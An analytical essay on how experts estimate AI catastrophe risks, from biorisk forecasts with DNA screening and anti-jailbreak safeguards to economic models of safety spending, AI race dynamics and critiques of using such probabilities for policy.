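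The relative falls could be about right even if the starting figures are too high, because an expert whose probabilities are all twice as high as they should be will still report the correct percentage reduction. But experts may also misjudge how much the measures reduce the risk. Many of the panel work on AI policy, which gives them some motive to believe that policy works.

### Why the risks cannot be added up

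The 18 risks, each at least 10%, add up to at least 180%, which can't be a probability. The categories overlap, so the sum counts some disasters more than once. If an AI system helps someone build a biological weapon, that belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and it might also have happened because companies were racing.

Someone might try to avoid the problem by calculating the chance that none of the 18 catastrophes happens. If each had exactly a 10% chance, and none of them made any other more or less likely, the chance of at least one would be:

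1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

But the risks are related. Weak governments and reckless companies would make nearly every catastrophe on the list more likely. In the extreme case, a single disaster would account for all the categories, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be no higher than the largest single estimate, 21.5%. The estimates are therefore compatible with anything from about 20% to near certainty. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as a high probability that at least one catastrophe will occur, because they never asked about that.

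The reductions can't be added either, because the categories overlap. Mitigations lowered the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks by 9 or 10 points each, but preventing one AI-designed epidemic would count toward both reductions. To find out how much mitigations reduce the total risk from AI, researchers would have to ask experts about it directly, in both scenarios.

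### What the one-line scenarios leave open

Each scenario was a single sentence, so the experts had to imagine the measures themselves. One expert who rated discrimination listed bias audits, more varied training data, human oversight and compliance with basic regulations. Another, who rated toxic content, expected stronger safety filters, better moderation, labels on AI-generated media, pressure from advertisers, and legal action against harassment. Both lists are reasonable, but they would cost different amounts and involve different people.

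The problem is worse when experts imagine measures of very different strength. Suppose a risk is 20% under business as usual. Half the experts picture companies testing their own models, which they think would lower the risk to 18%. The other half picture a government licence for every powerful system, which they think would lower it to 6%. The average estimate with mitigations is 12%, but no expert expects either measure to lower the risk to that level. A government that introduced company testing because of this result would get a much smaller reduction in risk than it expected.

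Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short. They worried that a more specific one, such as spending a certain percentage of GDP, would make experts focus on a number whose practical meaning even specialists wouldn't know. They also tested the survey on six people, who took "pragmatic mitigations" to mean realistic measures for the near future. This is some evidence that respondents didn't imagine a worldwide ban on AI, but the test was too small to show whether all 272 had roughly the same measures in mind.

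Another weakness is that the same experts answered for both scenarios. This largely cancels out differences in how pessimistic they are, but anyone who sees both scenarios can tell what is being tested, and would find it odd to give a higher risk after hearing that people had tried to reduce it. For all 24 risks, the fall was far too consistent to be due to chance, but this is weak evidence that mitigations work because the wording practically guaranteed a fall. Showing each scenario to a random half of the experts would fix this, as Grace and colleagues did with their wordings, but it would have left only 17 people per scenario for environmental harm.

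The biggest drops came from the biggest risks, which had further to fall. If mitigations cut every risk in half, a 20% risk would drop by 10 points and a 10% risk by 5, even though neither was easier to reduce. Saeri and colleagues mention this as one possible reason for the pattern. The others are that experts consider the biggest risks easier to reduce, or that work on them has already begun. They say their study can't separate these explanations. Relative falls allow a fairer comparison, and they differ somewhat. Six risks started below 10% and none ended below 5%, so none of those six fell by more than half, while competitive dynamics fell by well over half.

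Written comments alone are an unreliable guide to the panel's view of mitigations. Before the last round, experts on misalignment could read an AI-generated summary of their colleagues' comments. Scepticism about pragmatic mitigations dominated the summary. One person expected these mitigations to reduce the risk only "by a relatively small amount", and another pointed out that nobody has a unified theory of how AI systems come to have goals. Yet the group's average estimate fell by nearly half. Only 12 comments were submitted, although 125 people had listed misalignment among their areas of expertise, so the doubters may just have been more inclined to write.

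Finally, the scenarios don't explain why organizations and governments start to make an effort. An expert who imagines them reacting to a series of frightening accidents may picture a more dangerous world than one who imagines them acting out of good sense, so the estimates may reflect what prompted the effort as well as what it would achieve. Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask which measures would work, and they suggest a separate Delphi study on that.

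### One disaster and two named safeguards

Williams, Righetti and colleagues had already taken a more specific approach in July 2025. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, they asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. Participants gave estimates first with no assumptions, then for scenarios that specified what large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, can do. Some of these scenarios also included particular safeguards.

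The safeguards covered two kinds of company. AI companies would have to keep their most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody else could download one and strip out its protections, and guard against "jailbreaks", prompts that bypass a model's restrictions. Major economies would also require companies that make custom DNA and similar molecules to check who their customers are and whether an order looks suspicious.

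| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make the virus, but both safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts estimated that safeguards would lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% in a world where AI helps amateurs make a virus. The abstract gives 0.3%, 1.5% and 0.4% in quick succession, so readers can easily think the fall is from 1.5%. That mistake makes little difference to the size of the fall, but the 1.5% is the estimate for a world where AI does well on a test.

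The safeguards lower the median estimate of the risk by 68%, from 1.25% to 0.4%. They are unlikely to lower it much below 0.3%, because people could cause an epidemic without any help from AI. AI adds 0.95 percentage points to that 0.3%, and the safeguards remove 0.85 of them, or about 89%. This calculation is rough because it uses medians, but the typical expert clearly thought the two measures would prevent most of the added risk.

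That may seem like a lot to expect from two measures. But an attacker who needs both instructions from an AI and DNA from a supplier has to get past both. Suppose that each measure would stop 70% of the additional attackers on its own, and that getting past one doesn't make it any easier to get past the other. Then 30% of them get past the first measure, and 30% of those get past the second:

0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

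Together the measures stop 91%, close to what the experts' answers imply. They would stop a smaller share if people who can beat one safeguard can usually beat the other.

Nobody can check the 0.4% against experience, because there have been practically no sophisticated modern biological attacks. An expert who estimates the effect of DNA screening has to imagine both the attacks and how many would have failed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts this with computer security, where experts can consult decades of records on software flaws and break-ins. The paper recommends including specialists in biological weapons and in defences against them, as well as general biosecurity experts. In the 2025 study, 59% of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity alone and 17% in laboratory biology alone. That mixture is good for judging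 whether an amateur could grow a virus, but it may be less suited to judging whether a supplier would notice a false name on an order.

### A condition that was already true

Most participants thought that AI wouldn't match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. Williams, Righetti and colleagues then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, to test existing models. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had matched a top team by April 2025, before the study was published. Models had probably also gained a second ability on the list, answering long questions about biological threats.

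So an estimate that began as a hypothetical had become one about the real world. Someone who gave the median answers must have thought the ability unlikely to arrive by early 2026, the date the question specified. If *p* is its probability, and *r* is the risk of an epidemic without it, then:

0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Even if *r* were zero, *p* could be at most 20%. A consistent person who learned only that AI already had this ability would raise their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%.

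A later survey suggests that experts didn't react that way. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists some months after o3 had passed the test. The median estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. If anything, it should have been slightly higher, because the definition now also included outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage.

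There are several possible explanations. The experts were partly of different kinds, and some may not have heard about o3. Others may have decided, after a model passed the test, that the test was easier or less relevant than it had seemed. People told to imagine that AI matches top virologists may also imagine AI being far more advanced in every way, and so give an estimate that is too high for a world in which one model did well on one test. That would make safeguards seem to remove more danger than they do.

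Parry and colleagues studied a more direct measurement of the danger. Active Site, a nonprofit, had randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and given them eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Both groups could use the internet, and the second could also use several LLMs, some with their biological safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12% of the first group and 27% of the second to complete all three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

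When 65 of the forecasters saw this result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The result contradicted most of their forecasts, yet the change was modest, perhaps because the trial tested models from the summer of 2025 and the question was about 2028.

The forecasters also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models went differently. If a quarter of the novices with LLMs succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, the median estimate was 0.7%. If half of the novices with LLMs succeeded, it was 1.3%. The earlier experts had said 1.25% for a world in which AI lets half of non-experts make influenza. The tasks aren't the same, but it is mildly encouraging that the two groups gave such close answers to similar questions.

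The benefit of the safeguards therefore depends on how capable the AI is. The 0.85-point figure is for a world where half of amateurs can make influenza. After seeing the trial, forecasters expected only 7% of novices with LLMs to complete the main tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If they are right, there will be much less added risk for the safeguards to remove in 2028. But forecasters had thought that AI wouldn't pass the virology test until after 2030, so delaying the safeguards because of this forecast would be unwise.

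### Vague measures and named ones

| | Saeri and colleagues | Williams, Righetti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Catastrophe from AI-aided weapons and cyberattacks | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths |
| Period | Five years to late 2030 | 2028 only |
| Assumed measures | "Pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" | Proprietary models with protection against jailbreaks, and mandatory DNA screening |
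| Assumed AI ability | None stated | Half of non-experts can make influenza |
| Risk without measures | 21% (mean) | 1.25% (median) |
| Risk with measures | 12% (mean) | 0.4% (median) |
| Relative fall | 43% | 68% |

The larger fall on the right could come from the difference in harms, so it doesn't show that experts have more faith in named measures. The category of weapons and cyberattacks includes autonomous weapons and computer viruses, which DNA screening does nothing to stop. Safeguards are also unusually well suited to preventing an epidemic started by an amateur, because the amateur depends on a few suppliers. To measure the effect of naming, researchers would have to ask all the experts about the same harm and the same AI ability, giving a random half the vague description and the other half the named measures.

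Estimates that name a specific safeguard are more useful to a government. A minister who reads that "pragmatic" efforts would lower a risk from 21% to 12% can't tell which law to propose. If the estimate is for DNA screening, the minister can propose that, and if the experts turn out to be wrong, other people can work out why. Naming the safeguard also makes disagreement easier to interpret. Experts who give different figures for DNA screening disagree about screening or about attackers, while those who give different figures for "pragmatic mitigations" may only have different measures in mind.

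Even a named safeguard can be ambiguous. "Anti-jailbreaking measures" could mean that companies try to prevent jailbreaks or that they succeed. An expert who assumes success is already assuming much of the answer, as with Shah's estimate for very successful safety work. A better question would specify how well the measure performs, for example that jailbreaks take a skilled person a week to find, or ask experts to estimate that separately.

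Conditional estimates also leave out whether anyone will adopt the measures. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that both biological safeguards are in place by 2028, and that half of non-experts can make influenza by then. The risk is:

0.25 × 0.4% + 0.75 × 1.25% ≈ 1%

This is much closer to the figure without safeguards than to the figure with them. The 0.4% is still the right number for a government deciding whether to act, but anyone who quotes it as a forecast is assuming that the government has decided to act.

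The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel about the adoption of a different measure, a government restriction on the initial release of an AI system. The median expert gave a 25% chance of one by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Some forecasters expected governments to act late because companies were already holding back dangerous models voluntarily. If voluntary restraint takes the place of laws, a question that names a law should also describe what companies are doing without it. Otherwise some experts will compare the law with no restraint, and others with restraint that is nearly as strict.

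*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports how many experts agree that each of many safety measures is effective against four kinds of risk, but not how much each measure would lower the risk. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the most support, with strong agreement for all four kinds. Yet nearly all the experts could agree that incident reports help while expecting them to lower the risk by only a twentieth. For disruption of critical sectors, such as power or water supply, most of the measures had support from over half of the experts, so the ratings don't narrow the choice much.

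*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by contrast, defines a precise threat but includes no safeguard in its main estimate. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. According to the paper, the hardest part of building a very damaging one is finding an "elite exploit", a way to take over widely used software without any user clicking on anything. From past cases and a small survey of security experts and forecasters, the paper concludes that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop such exploits, worms that damage data could plausibly cost billions of dollars more each year. Researchers could ask the same people in a second round how much of that added cost would remain if, for example, software companies had to fix serious flaws within a week of learning about them.

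## How do models turn extra safety spending into lower risk?

Saeri and colleagues' Delphi panel estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from an AI's dangerous capabilities under business as usual and 12% with pragmatic mitigations. A government can't tell from these two estimates how much twice that effort would lower the risk. If each unit of effort removes the same number of percentage points, the risk would fall to 2.5%. If each unit removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, it would fall to 6.7%. If the pragmatic mitigations already include everything that works, it would stay at 12%.

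To decide how much to spend, the government needs a curve that gives the risk at every level of effort. Researchers have proposed several, but they have mostly assumed the shape.

### Jones's curve

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes it as given that someone will develop advanced AI. Jones, an economist at Stanford, then asks what share of GDP people should spend on making it safer. In the model, they face a single risk of extinction at the end of a ten-year period, and their spending during those ten years lowers it:

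risk = *r* × (1 − *f*) + *r* × *f* × (1 − *k*)^*Z*

Here *r* is the risk with no spending, *f* is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and *Z* is total spending in years of GDP. Spending one year's GDP removes a fraction *k* of the removable risk. Jones writes the last term as an exponential, which gives the same curve.

In the baseline case, *r* is 1%, and *f* and *k* are both 50%. Half a percentage point of risk therefore remains however much people spend. Spending a year's GDP halves the rest, so total risk falls from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it only to 0.625%.

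To value survival, Jones starts from the roughly $10 million that US government agencies place on preventing one death, which is 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Jones lowers the multiple to roughly 120 because the risk in the model is ten years away, when a person who is 40 today will have fewer years left to lose. Spending on safety should then rise until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of extra safety. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

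Jones's answer is that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 1.58 years' GDP in total:

0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^1.58 = 0.67%

The table shows how the answer changes when one assumption changes.

| Change to the baseline | Best spending, as a share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
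| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Optimal spending is lower when money does very little to reduce risk, because it isn't worth spending much, and when money reduces risk very effectively, because less is needed. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values for the main assumptions, including a starting risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly those where the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

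### Ten years of benefits, one year of costs

These figures are too high for Jones's own assumptions. If survival is worth 120 years of consumption, removing all the risk that spending can remove, half a percentage point, is worth 0.5% × 120, or 0.6 years of consumption. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of consumption and removes only a third of a percentage point, which is worth 0.4 years. This seems to happen because the equation for the best level of spending includes the safety bought by ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption.

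When all ten years of cost are included, the best level of spending in the baseline case is zero. The first 1% of a year's GDP would lower the risk by about 0.0035 percentage points, which is worth only 0.4% of a year's consumption. The best level also falls to zero in every other row of the table except the last, where it falls to about 5% of GDP a year.

The case for large spending depends on the starting risk. Under Jones's other baseline assumptions, spending becomes worthwhile once the starting risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, the best level of spending is about 8% of GDP a year.

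Jones chose the 1% as a cautious benchmark, and mentions that the median AI researcher in Grace and colleagues' survey said 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The model's input is the chance of extinction within about ten years if nobody spends anything on preventing it, which isn't quite what the survey measured. Asking the researchers about extinction alone, over a shorter period, would lower their estimates, while asking them to assume no safety effort would raise them.

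Some calculations leave out how well spending works. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk from AI, even if that risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks. They assume that the payment guarantees the good outcome. Their figure therefore measures the value of complete safety, which a government can't buy, so a government still needs to know how much risk the same money would remove in practice.

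### Two teams in a race

Jones assumes that society gets all the safety it pays for, but companies in a race might leave some of it unused. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability level between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk. If its safety level is *s*, its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

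Suppose there are two teams, *μ* is 1, and neither team knows its own ability or its rival's. Each team values its own success at 1, and values both a disaster and its rival's success at 0. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each has a 50% chance of winning.

Now one team considers lowering its safety to 0.79. Its chance of winning would rise by about one percentage point, and a win brings a safe AI about 80% of the time, so the gain is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. The cost is that its AI would be more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team cuts its safety. Its rival reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

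0.01 × *s* = 0.5 × 0.01, so *s* = 0.5

The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team has a 25% chance of winning safely. If both had taken full precautions, each would have had a 50% chance of winning safely. But either team would be worse off if it were the only careful one.

In a race, the benefit of safety research depends on how much speed a team must give up to use the results. A bigger safety budget would not help these two teams if the new precautions slowed them down as much as the old ones. But if research halved how much full safety lowers each team's score, both would choose full safety, and the risk of disaster would fall to zero.

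In general, when teams don't know anyone's ability, Armstrong and colleagues find that they choose this level of safety, up to a maximum of 1:

*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

*n* is the number of teams, and *e* is their enmity, which is 1 if a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster and 0 if it doesn't care who wins. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. It rises to 80% if there are five teams, and falls to zero if there are two teams with half the enmity. If two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's abilities, the chance is 67%, because the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows.

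These percentages aren't forecasts, because real companies can sell similar products side by side and some precautions make a product better. A little evidence suggests that people respond to competitive pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 paper, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The paper attributes the unsafe choices partly to the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, not only to a taste for risk. A company with lawyers, customers and a board might behave differently from these participants.

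In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies that divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed, the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept to the same pace, the risk would fall to 63%. But the lower danger makes it worthwhile for them to put more computing power into capabilities. The faster pace cancels a quarter of the benefit, so the risk falls only to 66%.

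Requiring all three companies to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power lowers the risk to 54% if they keep racing. Adding a common limit on capability research lowers it to 4%. The companies probably speed up more in the model than they would in reality, because in the model they gain nothing from serving customers during the race and can take computing power away from customers without penalty.

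More money can make a race to AGI more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk depending on how many firms are competing. Extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because they have room to invest in both speed and safety, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds*.

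### When each doubling helps equally

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a rule of thumb for problems whose difficulty nobody knows even roughly. He assumes that a problem stays unsolved until people have put in a certain amount of work, and that the required amount is equally likely to fall within any doubling across a plausible range. If the range runs from *x* to *y*, the chance of having solved the problem after *z* units of work is:

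log(*z* ÷ *x*) ÷ log(*y* ÷ *x*)

Suppose that making AI safe could take anywhere from 1,000 to 64,000 researcher-years, and that each doubling of effort within that range is equally likely to produce the solution. The range contains six doublings, so each has a one-in-six chance. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years then helps as much as going from 32,000 to 64,000, although the later step takes 32 times as much work. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% with the problem unsolved and 2% with it solved, each doubling lowers the expected risk by three percentage points.

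These chances apply before any work has been done. If 8,000 researcher-years of work have already failed to solve the problem, only three doublings are left, and the next one has a one-in-three chance of producing the solution. Failure so far makes the problem look harder overall, but it also rules out the easy possibilities.

In Jones's curve, by contrast, the first billion dollars and the hundredth billion remove almost the same amount of risk. The choice of curve matters most when spending is small compared with GDP. In a 2025 talk, Jones said that spending about $100 billion a year, or a third of 1% of US GDP, was straightforward to justify. But in the baseline case, ten years of spending at that rate would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.989%. That reduction is worth about 1.4% of a year's consumption, less than half of what the spending costs.

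Now suppose that spending starts at $1 billion a year, and that each of the first ten doublings removes an equal share of the removable half point of risk. Raising spending to $100 billion takes between six and seven doublings, so it would lower the risk to about 0.67%. The same $100 billion a year would then be worth roughly twelve times its cost. The starting risk, the removable share and the value of life are unchanged, so the difference comes entirely from the shape of the curve.

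Cotton-Barratt extends the rule to entire research fields, where people work on many problems of very different difficulty. If harder problems don't tend to be more valuable, and no single discovery is worth far more than the rest, each doubling of total work should again add roughly the same benefit. Safety research may not meet these conditions. For example, if making a system safe requires solving ten problems, solving nine might remove very little risk.

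### When doubling fails

The rule fails when people know that a solution needs some minimum amount of work. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with a predictable part that takes 1,000 units of work and another part of unknown difficulty. Fewer than 1,000 units achieve nothing, but success may come quickly after that. In early 2020, raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have given no appreciable chance of vaccinating the world against Covid-19, because delivering billions of doses costs far more than that. If safe AI required a $10 billion secure data centre, the first few doublings of a small budget would be just as useless unless they led someone else to pay for the rest.

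Extra people and computers may also be unable to replace time. If a research programme needs ten experiments in sequence and each takes a year, nobody can finish it in five years by hiring more staff. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, allows for this by assuming that half of a company's normal progress on safety needs no dedicated computing power, for example because the company learns from watching its existing models. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power devoted to it, so doubling that computing power speeds up overall progress by only about 21%. Over 18 months, this adds as much safety knowledge as nearly four more months at the old rate.

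Safety research can also speed up capabilities. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing AI development, companies would devote 25% of their computing power to safety and 5% to capability research. The proposal assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as devoting another 5% to capability research, which doubles the effective effort on capabilities. The safety work could still be worthwhile, but a curve that ignores this effect would overstate its benefit.

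A company might also use a safety improvement as a reason to take more risk. *Notes on risk compensation* gives the example of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. This training makes models more reliable, so it may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable and possibly more dangerous models.

### Opinion and assumption

The models combine a few elicited or measured numbers with many that their authors chose.

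| Model | Based on outside evidence or judgment | Assumed by the author |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | Value of life, from US government practice | Starting risk of 1%, share that money can remove, effect of a year's GDP |
| Armstrong and colleagues | None | How precautions affect speed and disaster, number of teams, their enmity |
| Gan | 18 months at full speed and 75% risk, from the AI Futures Project's example | Returns to safety research, share of danger that comes from speed |
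| Cotton-Barratt | The user's own judgment of the easiest and hardest plausible cases | Equal chance of success in each doubling |

Jones used surveys to inform the choice of starting risk, but the 75% in Gan's models has a weaker basis than its place in the table might suggest. The AI Futures Project said the figure was highly uncertain and gave it "for the sake of example". It also estimated that strict limits on each company's risk could lower the figure to about 40%. Gan treats that 40% as the result of a 12-month pause and uses it to work out how productive safety research is, so the steepness of his curve depends on one illustrative judgment about a different policy. Gan also tries a starting risk of 25%, but he assumes the pause removes the same proportion of the risk, so this doesn't test how well safety research works.

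That last quantity matters most for spending decisions, but no published survey seems to have asked experts for it directly. Bensinger's survey, reported in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, comes closest, but it compared the real world only with one that had made an enormous effort, so its results can't show how much the first extra thousand researchers would reduce risk. The safety leaders surveyed in 2026 said which areas deserved more resources, which ranks the areas but doesn't measure how much the extra resources would reduce risk.

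Christiano does specify an amount of work, guessing that a thousand people working for 20 years could halve the risk. If the risk is his made-up 10% loss of the future's value, that would be an average reduction of a quarter of a percentage point per thousand researcher-years. The average doesn't show whether the first thousand researcher-years would reduce the risk much more than the last.

A survey could ask experts to estimate the risk at $1 billion, $4 billion, $16 billion and $64 billion of yearly safety spending, with everything else the same. If their estimates fell by about the same number of points at each step, they would match Cotton-Barratt's rule. If the estimates hardly moved until the last step, they would imply a threshold. As with the Delphi study's two scenarios, it would be best to show each amount to a different group of experts.

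## Can these numbers guide decisions?

A survey like this would give a government a curve based entirely on opinions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't use such opinions to justify laws that restrict what people can do, such as a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download. A government has to justify such a law to the people it disadvantages, so it needs a forecaster who can explain where the probability came from. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to people forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to companies using the forecasts privately.

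### Three ways to defend a probability

A forecaster can base an estimate on similar past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers (the "reference class") might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. The adversarial collaboration gives them some support, because its two groups started from different comparisons with the past and hardly anyone changed their mind after two months of argument.

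A forecaster can also deduce the probability from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global famine, but scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky enough to ruin harvests. No comparable theory exists for losing control of AI. Most of the numbers in a chain like Carlsmith's are judgments, even though the chain looks like a deduction.

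The third option is to rely on a forecaster's good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor object that someone who predicts elections well may not predict AI well, and that mistakes about very unlikely events barely change ordinary scores. They imagine two forecasters, F, who always gives the exact probability, and G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. G's estimate for a one-in-a-million event is therefore 10,000 times too high. Being 95% sure that F would score better than G would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, a standard way of scoring probabilities, and about a trillion under another common rule.

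That makes the test look harder than it has to be. In the thought experiment, F and G forecast different events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so luck on all the other questions hides G's mistake. If they answered the same questions, and every question had a true probability below 1%, far fewer would be enough. Under the logarithmic rule, F's average lead per question and the variance of that lead both come to about ε ÷ 4, where ε is G's floor of 1%. The number of questions needed is then roughly:

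1.645² × (ε ÷ 4) ÷ (ε ÷ 4)² = 2.7 × 4 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 1,080

Researchers could ask experts to estimate the chances of a thousand rare events, then check the estimates against what happened. The results would show who exaggerates small risks in general, but not who exaggerates the risk from advanced AI.

*Long range subjective probability* scored forecasts of fairly rare events, made in 1988 and 1997 and looking up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. A nuclear war before 2022 would have erased the specialists' advantage, so even a 25-year record can depend on one event. Short-run accuracy doesn't help much in choosing between estimates of existential risk either, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' short-run accuracy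 and their estimates of that risk.

### Do the errors all push upwards?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect most estimates are too high. People often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, many forecasters have ties to effective altruism, and a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment to AI safety. Scoring may also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a number near the top of their range.

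The scoring argument is weaker than the others. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the scoring rule rewards them for reporting the mean, 0.505%. This is near the top of the range on a logarithmic scale, but it is also the number a government should use, for the same reason as in the example of the unseen coin.

There is also a good reason to distrust very low estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is:

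P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster, given sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster, given flawed)

If an argument implies a risk of one in a billion, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk would be one in a thousand if it were, the total risk is about one in a million. This is a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider as a test case, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the Earth. Someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million has to be extremely confident in their reasons for thinking it safe. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters should allow for such flaws, but add that a model can't be used to calculate its own chance of being wrong, so the final number is always partly a guess. This applies to low estimates as well as high ones.

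They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a political position, and someone else could put the burden on companies to show that a technology is safe before they release it.

### When a range is enough

Governments that ignore forecasts still have to guess. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace argues that a decision to rush or regulate a technology already relies on a guess about its harms and benefits, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than an official's unstated one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned of a disaster without large statistical trials to draw on, and NASA still had to choose between launching and waiting.

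Narayanan and Kapoor's essay recommends policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked whether, given the uncertainty, governments should also make sure their policies would help if the risk is high. The essay also rejects restrictions on AI development on the grounds that they are likely to increase existential risk, but that claim is itself a forecast, with no better reference class than the others.

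Many decisions depend only on whether the risk is above or below some threshold. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. A safety measure that removed a tenth of this risk would lower it by 0.038 percentage points on the first estimate and by 0.3 percentage points on the second.

| The measure is worth its cost if it removes at least | So the risk must be at least | Superforecaster | AI expert |
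|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 0.1% | Adopt | Adopt |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1% | Reject | Adopt |
| 1 percentage point | 10% | Reject | Reject |

The disagreement affects the decision only in the middle row. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, raises the possibility that people whose estimates differ tenfold could still support many of the same policies, such as making AI companies liable for harm. He also says that the true answer may lie outside the range of everyone's forecasts, so a policy that suits both groups could still be wrong.

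*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* uses an even weaker premise. It argues that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, can't be confident that humanity would survive it for long, and so shouldn't neglect the danger. This is a good argument for doing something, but a small research budget and a worldwide ban would both count as caution. A ban would give up far more, so a government choosing between them still has to decide which side of the threshold it is on.

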